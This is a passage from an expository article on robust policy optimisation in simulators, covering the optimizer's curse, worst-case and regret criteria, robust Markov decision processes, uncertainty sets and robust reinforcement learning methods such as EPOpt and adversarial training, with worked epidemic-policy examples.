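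This kind of structural bias could mislead policy design more generally. Suppose a labour ministry used the uncorrected firm to choose unemployment benefits. An audit of the parameters would find nothing wrong, because they would all match the published calibration, but the ministry would be setting benefits for a labour market with an eighth of the vacancies per unemployed person.

### Why optimisation makes errors worse

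Suppose a team scores 100 equally good policies, and each score contains an independent, normally distributed error with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 2.5 too high on average, because it belongs to the policy with the largest error. According to *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), the largest and smallest of 100 such errors are 5.015 apart on average, so by symmetry the largest is on average half that distance above zero.

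Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces their figures, which show an overrating of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. He also gives a short proof that works for any unbiased scores. Let v be a policy's true value and v̂ its score, with c for the chosen policy and b for the policy that is really best. Then

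$$\hat v_c - v_c \;\ge\; \hat v_c - v_b \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b$$

The first step holds because b is at least as good as c, and the second because c has the highest score. The error on the right averages zero, since nobody selected b for its score. The error on the left, which is the team's disappointment, must therefore average zero or more.

The figure of 2.5 is close to a worst case. If one policy really is much better than the others, the team will usually choose it because it is better, not because the simulator overrates it. Policies tested in the same simulator also share many errors, and a simulator that exaggerates deaths equally under every policy doesn't change their ranking. If the errors of any two policies have a correlation of 0.75, the winner is overrated by 1.25 instead of 2.5.

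Reinforcement learning makes matters worse because it searches through far more than 100 policies, and its policies can steer the simulation towards situations where the simulator is wrong. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 per cent accurate on average and still be wrong about a single crucial transition, which a learner then finds and visits repeatedly. In an epidemic simulator, the error might be an unrealistically fast recovery after a very short lockdown. Historical data would hardly reveal it if no government had tried such a lockdown, but a planner could base its whole strategy on it.

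Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against a second learner that looks for policies whose simulated and real values differ most. In their control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the regions that mattered by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. But the method needs new data from the real environment about the policies the second learner finds, and a health ministry can't impose a strange lockdown just to improve its simulator.

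More data of the usual kind may not help either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) gives an example in which a measure's benefit rises in a straight line with its strength and then collapses. Suppose the benefit reaches 100 at 99 per cent strength and falls to zero at full strength. A straight line through zero, fitted to unlimited data from every strength, has a typical error of less than 6 points. Yet it predicts that full strength is best, with a benefit of 99.5, when the true benefit is zero. Evaluating the choice with a second model fitted to fresh data would give the same wrong answer, because the two lines would be identical.

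Bastani and colleagues also tested a realistic case, the assignment of refugees to cities where they are likely to find work. They built artificial data in which no assignment could do better than chance, then applied a published method that uses fitted models both to choose assignments and to evaluate them. The method produced estimated employment gains of around 60 per cent. Published estimates for real programmes range from 22 to 75 per cent, so estimates of that size do not by themselves show whether the matching works. One of the original teams has since estimated the gains without relying on a fitted model.

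The same evaluation method is common. Bastani and colleagues examined 55 papers published in *Management Science* between 2015 and 2024 that fitted a model, optimised a decision and reported an improvement. They found that 53 relied on fitted models to measure the improvement, and 35 of those 53 used exactly the same model for evaluation and optimisation. Most of these papers are about pricing or health care and do not use reinforcement learning. But the gains reported for planners scored in their own training simulators deserve the same doubt, because those planners are also evaluated on the model used to optimise them.

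Only three of the 53 papers used robust optimisation, choosing policies for the least favourable parameters near the estimates. This protects against errors in the parameters but not in the form of the model, so it would not help if the model wrongly assumed a straight line.

### What a safer choice could mean

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust high scores towards what one would have expected beforehand. This removes the overrating if the prior expectations are sound, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities would come from. Another approach is to judge each policy in several models and change the definition of "best". There are several ways to do this, and they can lead to different choices even when the decision is very simple.

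Suppose a government must choose between light, moderate and strict restrictions without knowing whether transmission is low, central or high. The made-up losses below combine the harm from disease and the harm from the restrictions, averaged over chance events within each scenario. The expected loss and the tail average are calculated with probabilities of 0.2 for low transmission, 0.7 for central and 0.1 for high.

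| Restrictions | Low | Central | High | Expected loss | Average of worst 20% | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 10 | 20 | 90 | **25** | 55 | 90 | 44 |
| Moderate | 25 | 30 | 50 | 31 | **40** | 50 | **15** |
| Strict | 45 | 45 | 46 | 45.1 | 45.5 | **46** | 35 |

Ordinary training on a nominal model uses only the central column, so it results in light restrictions, with a loss of 20, and does not account for the loss of 90 outside that column.

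*Expected loss* weights the loss in each scenario by the scenario's probability and sums the results. For light restrictions, this gives 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 20 + 0.1 × 90 = 25, the lowest of the three policies, so considering all the scenarios does not change the choice here. The criterion assumes that the probabilities are trustworthy and that a loss of 90 is exactly nine times as bad as a loss of 10. The choice can depend heavily on a probability that nobody knows well. If the chance of high transmission were between about 22 and 80 per cent, with the other two scenarios keeping their relative weights, moderate restrictions would have the lowest expected loss, and above that range strict restrictions would.

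The *worst-case* criterion compares the largest loss in each row, without using probabilities. Strict restrictions have the smallest, at 46, followed by moderate ones at 50. Choosing strict over moderate restrictions saves 4 points of loss under high transmission, but adds 15 under central transmission and 20 under low. That makes sense if the government has no basis for assigning probabilities, or if some losses are so bad that it must avoid them almost regardless of what else it loses. It makes less sense if the worst scenario is in the table only because somebody could imagine it. The criterion doesn't always favour strict restrictions, since the robust rule for the ministry with two choices was never to restrict.

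The average over the worst tail, which specialists call *conditional value at risk*, lies between these two. The government chooses a share of the probability, such as the worst 20 per cent, and averages the losses within it. For light restrictions, the worst 20 per cent consists of the 10 per cent chance of high transmission and another 10 per cent from the central scenario, so the average is (90 + 20) / 2 = 55. Moderate restrictions have the lowest average, 40.

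The size of the tail matters as much as the probabilities. In this example, strict restrictions are best if the tail is smaller than about 13 per cent, moderate ones if it is between 13 and 50 per cent, and light ones if it is larger. Using a tail of 100 per cent is the same as using expected loss. The criterion still requires probabilities, including those of rare scenarios, which are the hardest to estimate. Somebody must also decide how cautious to be, because the data can't determine that choice.

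*Minimax regret* compares each measure with the best one for the scenario that turns out to be true. If transmission is high, strict restrictions are best with a loss of 46, so light restrictions have a regret of 90 − 46 = 44. If transmission is low, strict restrictions have a regret of 45 − 10 = 35. The largest regret for moderate restrictions is 15, also under low transmission, so they win. In symbols, with L for the loss of measure a in model m, the criterion is

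$$\min_a \max_m \Big[ L(a,m) - \min_b L(b,m) \Big]$$

This criterion also needs no probabilities. It suits an official who expects a later inquiry to ask how much better the government could have done. It assumes that this comparison with hindsight is the right one, and it has the odd consequence that adding a measure the government would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth measure that has a loss of 100 under low and central transmission but only 10 under high transmission. Its largest regret is 90, so the government would not choose it. But it lowers the smallest achievable loss under high transmission to 10, which gives moderate restrictions a regret of 40 in that scenario and strict ones 36. The choice therefore moves from moderate to strict restrictions. Expected loss and the worst case don't have this problem, since they score each measure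 independently of the others.

The choice is also usually less final than it looks in the table. A learned policy can start with light restrictions and tighten them if infections rise, which reduces the loss under high transmission as long as the rise is detected early enough.

The policy each criterion selects depends on which scenarios are in the table. Without the high-transmission column, light restrictions have the lowest loss in both remaining scenarios, so every criterion selects them, including the worst-case criterion.

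## How does a robust Markov decision process plan for the worst case?

In the table of light, moderate and strict restrictions, finding the worst case meant reading the largest loss in each row. This is harder for a planner that decides every week, because each policy, or rule for choosing actions, has a different return under every candidate model, and there may be infinitely many models. A *robust Markov decision process* adds an *uncertainty set*, the collection of models under which the policy should perform well, to an ordinary Markov decision process. It judges each policy by its lowest expected return over that set, and makes the problem manageable by working out the worst case one state at a time.

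Researchers have studied such problems since the 1970s. Much of the current theory goes back to *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2003).

### Adding a minimum to the Bellman equation

The ordinary Bellman equation averages the value of next week's state over a single set of transition probabilities. The robust version allows a whole set of plausible probabilities 𝒫(s,a) for each state and action, and uses whichever member gives the lowest total:

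$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V(s')\Big]$$

The planner acts as if an adversary will see its action and then choose the probabilities. This imagined adversary is a way to calculate the return the planner can count on if the true model is in the set.

Suppose the health ministry trusts every number in its table except the chance that infections stay high under restrictions, which could be anything from 40 to 80 per cent. Like the ordinary calculation, *robust value iteration* starts both values at zero and improves them pass by pass. But before calculating the total for each state and action, it finds the worst probabilities given the current guess. From the second pass onwards, high infections have the lower value, so the adversary always picks 80 per cent.

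| Pass | Low infections, best action | High infections, open | High infections, restrict (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −9 | −12 |
| 2 | −1.8 | −15.5 | −17.8 |
| 3 | −4.2 | −20.3 | −22.2 |
| Limit | −18.75 | −37.5 | −39 |

The result is the lenient rule, which is never to restrict. Its guaranteed return from the high state is −37.5. Its return is 7.5 points lower than the ordinary rule's if the chance is really 50 per cent, and 5.4 points higher if it is 80 per cent.

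Iyengar proves that the passes converge to a single answer. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the bracketed totals for any given action and probabilities differ by at most γd, and taking a minimum and then a maximum can't widen that gap. Each pass therefore multiplies the error by at most the discount factor of 0.8, the same guarantee as in ordinary planning. The initial guess is wrong by 37.5, so 27 passes are enough to bring the error below 0.1.

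### Why the worst case has to separate

In the robust equation, the adversary's choice of probabilities for one state and action doesn't limit its choices for any other. This assumption is called *rectangularity* because the set of models is then a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals.

It is needed for the following step in the derivation. Let p be the adversary's choice for this week and q its choices for all later weeks. If p doesn't restrict q, the adversary can minimise the later rewards first and then choose p:

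$$\min_{p,\,q}\ \mathbb E_p\big[r+\gamma\,\mathbb E_q[\text{later rewards}]\big]=\min_p\ \mathbb E_p\Big[r+\gamma\,\min_q\mathbb E_q[\text{later rewards}]\Big]$$

The inner minimum on the right is the value of next week's state, so the problem can be solved one week at a time. If one unknown quantity affects several weeks or states, the two sides can differ, because the p that is worst this week may rule out the worst q.

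Iyengar illustrates the problem with an urn that contains 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportions. Somebody draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. A bet that pays 1 if the ball is red is worth 1/3, whatever the mix of blue and green. But a rectangular adversary can choose a different mix at each stage. At the first stage, it makes all 60 balls green, so the chance of "not green" is only 1/3. At the second, it makes all 60 blue, so the chance of red given "not green" is also 1/3. The worst-case value of the bet is therefore 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, which no single urn could produce.

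Policy simulators often have this structure. Public compliance may determine how well restrictions work at both low and high infection levels, so a model that treats the two effects as unrelated will include combinations that can't occur. Iyengar considers rectangularity more reasonable when enough time passes between visits to the same state for conditions to change. Traffic may be different by the time a driver returns to a junction, but a data network may route its next packet before anything has changed.

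A weaker form of the assumption, *s-rectangularity*, lets the adversary choose separately for each state but links its choices for different actions in the same state. The ministry could then assume that its estimates for opening and for restricting aren't both as wrong as possible. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) reports that this makes the model less pessimistic and typically improves the resulting policy. However, the best policy may have to choose its action at random, which an elected government would struggle to defend. Under the stricter form, (s,a)-rectangularity, there is always a best policy that takes the same action every time in a given state.

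The adversary may change the probabilities every week, while the true ones may be fixed but unknown. Iyengar shows that this difference doesn't affect the worst-case value of a stationary policy, one that always responds to a given state in the same way. But it can matter for a planner that remembers what happened. In an example from *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), one of two actions always leads to a good state and the other to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. The best stationary policy keeps choosing at random. A planner with memory can choose at random once, see the result, and take the better action from then on. With a discount factor of 0.9, this raises the guaranteed return from 2.37 to 4.29, out of a possible 4.74. A robust policy that can't learn from experience may therefore be more cautious than it needs to be.

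### What happens without rectangularity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) showed that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case.

In one proof, Grand-Clément turns a well-known puzzle into a robust policy evaluation. A traveller starts at home on a map of n towns connected by one-way roads. The planner has no decisions to make, and the traveller moves at random with probabilities that the adversary chooses. Each period spent at home, including the first, earns a reward of 1, so the adversary wants to keep the traveller away.

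The adversary must follow one rule that links the towns. For each town, the probabilities of arriving there from all the other towns (and from the town itself, if a road loops back) must add up to 1. This rule ensures that the average time between visits home is at most n periods. The lowest conceivable return is then

$$1+\gamma^n+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^n}$$

The adversary can achieve it only if the traveller always takes exactly n periods to get home, which requires a round trip that visits every town once. Calculating the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists. This is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is NP-hard. Without the arrival rule, the adversary could choose the roads out of each town separately, and value iteration would find the worst case quickly.

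The uncertainty set in this proof is convex, so any mixture of two models in the set is also in it. Convexity often makes optimisation easier, but the planning problem here is still hard. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) likewise describes the general planning problem as strongly NP-hard for both convex and non-convex sets.

Modifying the Bellman equation is unlikely to solve this problem. In *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2024) shows that whenever an equation of this general kind solves a non-rectangular problem, some rectangular set gives the same answers. A team whose uncertainties are linked can still enlarge its set until it is rectangular. The guarantee still holds, because adding models can only lower the worst-case value, but it may be far too pessimistic, as in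 the urn example. Ho and colleagues also mention models in which a few shared factors determine the probabilities in many states, and some of these are tractable.

NP-hardness concerns the most difficult cases, and some sets that matter in practice are much easier to handle. Suppose a team has ten complete epidemic simulators and believes that one of them is right. This set isn't rectangular, but the team can find a policy's worst case by running it in all ten. Finding the best policy for all ten may still be hard, so the team might have to settle for a good one.

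### Measuring the distance between models

For each state and action, many robust planners build a set of all distributions within a certain distance of the nominal probabilities. The choice of distance determines which errors the planner prepares for.

Suppose next week's state is good with probability 0.9 and bad with probability 0.1. The good state is worth 100 and the bad one 0, so the nominal value is 90, ignoring this week's reward and discounting.

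*Total variation* is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. With a limit of 0.1, the adversary moves 0.1 from the good state to the bad one, and the value falls to 80. When there are more states, the adversary moves probability from the best ones to the worst until it reaches the limit.

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* and the *chi-squared distance* depend on how large each change is compared with the nominal probability. For a distribution q and nominal probabilities p, they are

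$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_s q(s)\log\frac{q(s)}{p(s)},\qquad \chi^2(q,p)=\sum_s\frac{(q(s)-p(s))^2}{p(s)}$$

A KL limit of about 0.044 or a chi-squared limit of about 0.111 also lowers the value to 80. With only two outcomes, the choice of distance just changes the scale used to measure the limit.

The differences show up when there is a third state, a disaster worth −1,000 that has zero probability under the nominal model. *Wasserstein distance* multiplies the probability moved by how far it moves, so the modeler has to specify how far apart the states are. Here the good and bad states are 1 unit apart, and the disaster is 4 units beyond the bad state.

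| Distance | Limit | Worst-case value, two states | Worst-case value, disaster added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 80 | −20 |
| KL divergence | 0.044 | 80 | 80 |
| Chi-squared | 0.111 | 80 | 80 |
| Wasserstein | 0.1 | 80 | 65 |

Under total variation, moving probability to the disaster adds no more to the distance than moving it to the bad state, so the adversary moves the full 0.1 to the disaster. Under KL and chi-squared, giving any probability to an event with a nominal probability of zero makes the distance infinite, so the disaster has no effect. Under Wasserstein distance, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.025 from the bad state to the disaster, which uses up the limit because 0.025 × 4 = 0.1.

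An event that never occurred in the historical data often gets an estimated probability of zero. A KL set around that estimate excludes the event, however wide the set is. A total variation set includes it but may treat a catastrophe as just as plausible as a mild setback. Wasserstein distance offers a compromise if the modellers can justify the distances they assign between states. But none of these sets helps if the simulator has no state for the event, as with the pandemic simulator that could represent only one variant of the virus.

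Iyengar nevertheless favours KL sets because they are grounded in statistics. The number of observations determines how wide a KL set must be to contain the true probabilities with, say, 95 per cent confidence, although choosing the width raises other problems. Iyengar also shows that a chi-squared set with the same limit fits inside the KL set, and that a suitably sized total variation set contains it. Either can therefore approximate the KL set, but the chi-squared set may understate the worst case and the total variation set may overstate it.

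The extra minimisation takes some computing time. Nilim and El Ghaoui found that it doesn't increase the worst-case complexity of the calculation, and concluded that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". In Iyengar's tests, however, robust value iteration was noticeably slower. With 500 states, ten actions and chi-squared sets, it needed about as many passes as ordinary value iteration but took nearly twice as long. With 2,000 states, it took 650 seconds, compared with 136 for the ordinary method. Iyengar hadn't optimised the code and called the results preliminary. Ho and colleagues have since developed faster algorithms for s-rectangular sets. These algorithms are often slower than ordinary planning only by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the problem's size.

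### A penalty in place of a limit

A planner can also let the adversary choose any probabilities but charge it for departing from the nominal model. With a penalty parameter θ (theta), the robust equation becomes

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big\{r(s,a)+\min_q\Big[\gamma\sum_{s'}q(s')V(s')+\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\Big]\Big\}$$

The adversary's best choice has a simple form, known as *exponential tilting*. It multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that is larger for worse states, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

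$$q(s')\ \propto\ p(s')\,\exp\!\big(-\gamma V(s')/\theta\big)$$

In the example with two states, no discounting and θ = 100, the good state's weight is 0.9 × e⁻¹ ≈ 0.331 and the bad state's weight is 0.1 × e⁰ = 0.1. After the weights are rescaled to sum to 1, the probability of the bad state is 0.1 / 0.431 ≈ 0.232, and the expected value falls from 90 to about 76.8.

The tilted probabilities have a KL divergence of about 0.073 from the nominal ones, so a KL set with that limit also gives 76.8. The penalised objective is higher, at about 84.1, because it adds back the adversary's penalty of 100 × 0.073. The parameter of 100 is also the rate at which the worst-case value falls as the limit rises from this point, so raising the limit by 0.001 lowers the value by about 0.1. *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal, 2025) calls the corresponding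 quantity in a KL-limited problem the marginal cost of robustness.

A smaller θ lowers the penalty on departures and makes the planner more cautious. With θ = 1,000 the expected value is 89.1, and with θ = 50 it is 54.9. θ is measured in the same units as the rewards, so the effect of a given θ depends on how large the rewards are. If the good state were worth 1,000 instead of 100, θ = 100 would raise the probability of the bad state above 99.9 per cent.

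Economists know this approach as *multiplier preferences*, which Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent developed to describe people who have a preferred model of the economy but suspect it is wrong. Such a person maximises expected well-being while allowing for distorted beliefs, with a penalty for beliefs that stray far from the preferred model. According to Rawat's survey, Hansen and Sargent arrived independently at the same equation as the engineers. A central bank that used this approach would set interest rates as if bad economic outcomes were somewhat more likely than its model predicts.

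The same equation describes a decision-maker who trusts the model completely but dislikes risk in a particular way, which economists call exponential utility. In the example, this person would value the gamble between 100 and 0 the same as a certain 84.1. We therefore can't tell from a government's cautious choices whether it doubts its model or dislikes risk.

### A saver facing lower incomes

Rawat tested exponential tilting on a household that decides how much of its wealth to spend in each period. A treasury that builds up reserves faces a similar decision. The household's income is between 1 and 5, its savings earn 2 per cent per period, and its discount factor is 0.95. Its well-being in each period is −1 divided by its spending, so returns are negative and periods of low spending reduce them most.

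Under the nominal model, high incomes are common and the average income is 3.8. For the test, Rawat shifted the probabilities towards low incomes, which reduced the average to 2.4. The informed policy in the table was optimised for the shifted incomes.

| Policy | Return, nominal incomes | Return, shifted incomes | Deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −4.941 | −8.694 | 76.0% |
| Robust, θ = 5 | −4.942 | −8.672 | 75.5% |
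| Robust, θ = 2 | −4.948 | −8.486 | 71.5% |
| Informed | −5.465 | −7.606 | 39.2% |

Robustness lowered the return by almost nothing under the nominal model, but it didn't help much when incomes fell. The percentages slightly understate its benefit, because each compares a policy with its own nominal return, and the informed policy's nominal return is worse. Under the shifted incomes, the standard policy is 1.088 points behind the informed policy, and the more robust policy closes 0.208 points of that gap, or about 19 per cent.

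The benefit was small partly because the shift was much larger than the one the robust policy was designed to handle. The chance of the lowest income rose from 5 to 30 per cent, and that of the highest fell from 35 to 10 per cent, so the ratio of the first chance to the second grew by a factor of 21. With θ = 2, tilting produces a factor that large only if the two incomes differ by about 6.4 points in future value. That gap is larger in magnitude than the household's entire return under the nominal model, which is about −5, and a single period's income can't matter that much to a household that can save.

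Saving also can't replace the lost income. When incomes shift, the standard policy's return falls by 3.753 points. The informed policy, which is the best policy for the new incomes, would have avoided only 1.088 of those points. A smaller θ might have recovered more of that 1.088, but no spending rule could have avoided the rest of the loss.

Rawat also trained versions of these policies with Q-learning. For the robust versions, the target used the worst-case value of the next state instead of the average over simulated outcomes. The robust versions learned the same spending rules that exact robust planning produced, so poor learning doesn't explain the small benefit.

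Robustness made a larger difference in Iyengar's experiments, which used randomly generated problems about when to stop a process and collect a reward. Policies built for 95 per cent confidence had a return about 15 per cent lower under the nominal model, but their worst-case return was more than 2.5 times the ordinary policy's. This comparison favours robust planning because it measures worst-case return within the set, which is what a robust policy optimises. Rawat instead chose one particular shift without regard to what the robust policies were designed to handle, and shifts in the real world might be just as unrelated to their design.

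### How much data does robust learning need?

In the examples so far, the planner is given the nominal probabilities. If these probabilities are only implicit in the simulator's code, the learner has to estimate them from simulated transitions. Theorists usually assume that the learner can start the simulator in any state, try any action and record what happens next, any number of times. They then ask how many of these samples the learner needs to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of the best possible.

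*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, November 2026) gives new bounds for KL sets and collects the best known bounds for other distances. The table shows the order of magnitude of these bounds for each state-action pair, without constants and logarithmic factors. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, δ is the limit on the distance, and m is the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model. The last column gives an example with γ = 0.9, δ = 0.1 and m = 0.001.

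| Uncertainty set | Samples per state and action | Compared with ordinary learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 / [(1−γ)³ε²] | 1 |
| Total variation | min{1/δ, 1/(1−γ)} / [(1−γ)²ε²] | 1 |
| Chi-squared | [1 + √δ/(1−γ)] / [(1−γ)³ε²] | about 4 |
| KL, earlier best | 1 / [m(1−γ)⁴ε²] | 10,000 |
| KL, November 2026 | [1 + min{exp(δ/m), √δ/m} + √δ/(1−γ)] / [(1−γ)³ε²] | about 320 |

The chi-squared and new KL formulas are written for limits below 1. The last column doesn't rank the distances, because a limit of 0.1 means something different for each.

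Learning with total variation sets takes no more samples than ordinary learning. Wide sets take fewer, because the adversary can send the planner to the worst state with probability δ in every period, which limits how much the distant future can add to differences between states. With δ = 0.5, the figure in the last column would be 0.2. However, a policy learned with a wide set may be very cautious.

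KL sets are more demanding because the adversary can multiply the probability of a rare event many times, so the learner has to estimate rare events accurately. In the example, the new bound is about 30 times lower than the earlier one, but it still grows as the rarest event becomes rarer. Some of the first bounds for KL sets were much higher because they included a factor of e^(1/(1−γ)), which is about 22,000 when γ = 0.9. If the limit is small enough, the new bound falls to the same order as the bound for ordinary learning.

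When the limit reaches log(1/m), about 6.9 in this example, the adversary can put all the probability on the worst state that the nominal model allows. The learner then only needs to learn which transitions are possible. Wang and colleagues prove that this takes about 1/m samples for each state and action, up to logarithmic factors, and that no fewer will do. Between the extremes, their upper and lower bounds match only in some ranges, so the exact requirement is still unknown in the others.

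All these figures apply to each pair of state and action separately. The health ministry has only four such pairs, but a planner that sorts infections into ten bands for each of fourteen age groups has 10¹⁴ states. That is too many to visit even once, so large simulators need methods that approximate the worst case.

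## How are policies made robust in large simulators?

When a simulator has too many states for robust value iteration, a learner has to work from samples. It runs the simulator from start to finish many times, records the return of each run, and adjusts a neural network so that choices followed by high returns become more likely. Robust training changes part of this loop, such as which version of the simulator each run uses, which runs count toward the update, or which other agents act in them. Most of these methods come from robotics, where a policy trained in simulated physics has to work on a real machine.

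### Drawing a new model for every run

*Domain randomisation* draws the simulator's uncertain parameters at random before each run and keeps them fixed until the run ends. The learner doesn't see the draw. After a batch of runs, it updates the policy using all of them. If J(π, m) is the expected return of policy π in model m, and D is the distribution from which the models come, the objective is

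$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{m\sim D}\big[J(\pi,m)\big]$$

Training a policy across varied simulator parameters applies the expected-loss criterion to whole policies, so it aims for good average performance without any guarantee about the worst case. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) describes an early success from 2018, when a team varied friction, mass, table height and other parameters in simulation and trained a robot that could push a puck to a target on a real table.

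Suppose the chance that infections stay high under the health ministry's restrictions is equally likely to be anywhere between 40 and 80 per cent. When infections start high, the ordinary rule of restricting whenever they are high has an average return of −33.9, compared with −37.5 for never restricting. Domain randomisation would therefore keep the restrictions, while worst-case planning over the same range drops them.

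Domain randomisation can also fail at its own objective, which is to maximise average reward across the training range. Vinitsky and colleagues trained a simulated two-legged runner, the half-cheetah, with friction between 0.1 and 0.9 times its normal value and body mass between 0.5 and 1.5 times. Tested on the same ranges, its average reward was 3,864, compared with 5,659 for a policy trained without randomisation. The randomised policy had become good at running on slippery ground and poor at everything else. The researchers blame the objective for allowing such trade-offs. That can't be the whole explanation, because a policy that maximised the average over this range would score at least as high as the ordinary one, so training must have failed to find the best policy. With friction between 0.5 and 1.5 times normal, domain randomisation gave the most robust policy of all those tested,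 so the result depended heavily on the range the researchers chose.

### Training on the worst runs

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, kept the random draws but changed which runs count. Each round of their algorithm has four steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of parameters from the chosen distribution.
2. Run the current policy once in each of the 240 resulting models.
3. Rank the runs by return and keep the worst share, for example the worst 10 per cent.
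4. Update the policy using only those 24 runs.

The objective is the average result over a chosen share of the worst models, called the tail average or conditional value at risk. In the ministry's case, the worst tenth of models has chances between 76 and 80 per cent. The ordinary rule averages −41.7 over these models, so never restricting is better. The choice switches from the ordinary rule to never restricting when the share falls below about half.

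Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the method on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with uncertain body mass, ground friction, joint damping and inertia. They evaluated each policy on a grid of parameter values.

| Models or runs used in training | Average return | 10th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One model with average parameters | 1,710 | 414 |
| All runs from the varied models | 3,224 | 1,354 |
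| Worst 50% of runs | 3,122 | 1,196 |
| Worst 10% of runs | 3,063 | 2,848 |
| Worst 5% of runs | 2,889 | 2,633 |

Varying the models almost doubled the average return. Training on the worst tenth then more than doubled the 10th percentile and lowered the average by only 5 per cent. But training on the worst half did not improve the 10th percentile, and narrowing the share from 10 to 5 per cent lowered both figures, so a team can't assume that more caution in training gives a more robust policy.

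In another test, Rajeswaran and colleagues held body mass fixed in training and varied only the other three parameters. The policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though less well than when they had varied mass too. So training on some errors also gives some protection against errors left out of training, at least when the two have similar physical effects.

EPOpt ranks single runs, and a run can go badly because of its parameters or because of bad luck. Luck matters little for the hopper, but it can matter more in a social simulator. If an epidemic simulator starts with a handful of cases, the worst tenth of runs may be those in which the disease happened to spread early. Training on those runs would prepare the policy for bad luck instead of a wrong model. Running each model several times and ranking the averages would separate the two, but it would take several times as much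 computation.

### A second learner as the adversary

Both methods draw their models without regard to the policy's weaknesses. In *robust adversarial reinforcement learning*, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017, a second learner looks for those weaknesses. It applies limited forces to the robot during each run, and its reward is the negative of the robot's. The two learners take turns, with one training for a while as the other stays fixed. With ν for the adversary's policy, they are trying to solve

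$$\max_\pi\ \min_\nu\ J(\pi,\nu)$$

If training found the exact solution, the robot's return against any permitted adversary would be at least this value. The team has to decide what the adversary can change and by how much, but doesn't have to estimate which disturbances are likely. In an epidemic simulator, the adversary might control compliance each week, much as the second learner in Venugopalan and colleagues' work distorts the planner's orders.

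A policy trained against an adversary may learn to beat only that adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops. An adversary that always reduces compliance in the fourth week of a lockdown could likewise teach a planner to end every lockdown after three weeks.

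They tested for this by swapping adversaries between training runs that differed only in their random starting points. Policies trained against a single adversary did well against their own and very badly against the others, although all the adversaries had the same limits. A high score at the end of training was therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform in the worst case.

Their remedy is to train a population of adversaries. Before each simulation run, the algorithm picks one at random, and afterwards it updates that adversary and the policy. If the policy specialises against one adversary, another can gain by doing something different. The objective doesn't require the adversaries to differ, so their variety comes only from their random starting points and the noise in training. Policies trained against three adversaries still performed well against adversaries from other training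 runs.

The table below gives average rewards in eight further tests per robot, in which the team changed the friction of individual body parts. The ant is a four-legged robot.

| Training | Hopper | Half-cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| Domain randomisation | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
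| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |

Populations of adversaries helped clearly on the hopper and the half-cheetah, but hardly at all on the ant. Domain randomisation performed best on two of the three robots, though it had the advantage of training with varied friction and mass, while the adversaries could only add small errors to the robot's motor commands. With the total number of simulated steps held constant, the hopper's results improved as adversaries were added, up to three, and then tended to decline, perhaps because each adversary got less training.

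### Starting with a smaller uncertainty set

A learner that faces the worst case from the start may never produce a good run to learn from. Rajeswaran and colleagues found that learning became unstable when they discarded the better runs from the start, so they used all the runs for the first half of training. *Curriculum* methods apply the same idea to the uncertainty set, which starts small and is widened during training.

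The method of Satheesh and colleagues does this for KL sets. It relies on a formula that turns the search for the worst probabilities into a search for one number, θ:

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(q\|p)\le\delta}\mathbb E_q[V]=\max_{\theta>0}\Big\{-\theta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{-V/\theta}\big]-\theta\delta\Big\}$$

The right-hand side uses only the nominal probabilities p, so the learner can estimate it from ordinary simulator runs. In a large simulator, a neural network estimates the best θ for each state and action.

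The best θ is the same marginal cost of robustness as before, and the curriculum uses it to set the pace at which the limit δ grows:

$$\delta_{\text{new}}=\delta+\eta\Big[2c\,(\delta_{\text{target}}-\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\bar\theta\Big]$$

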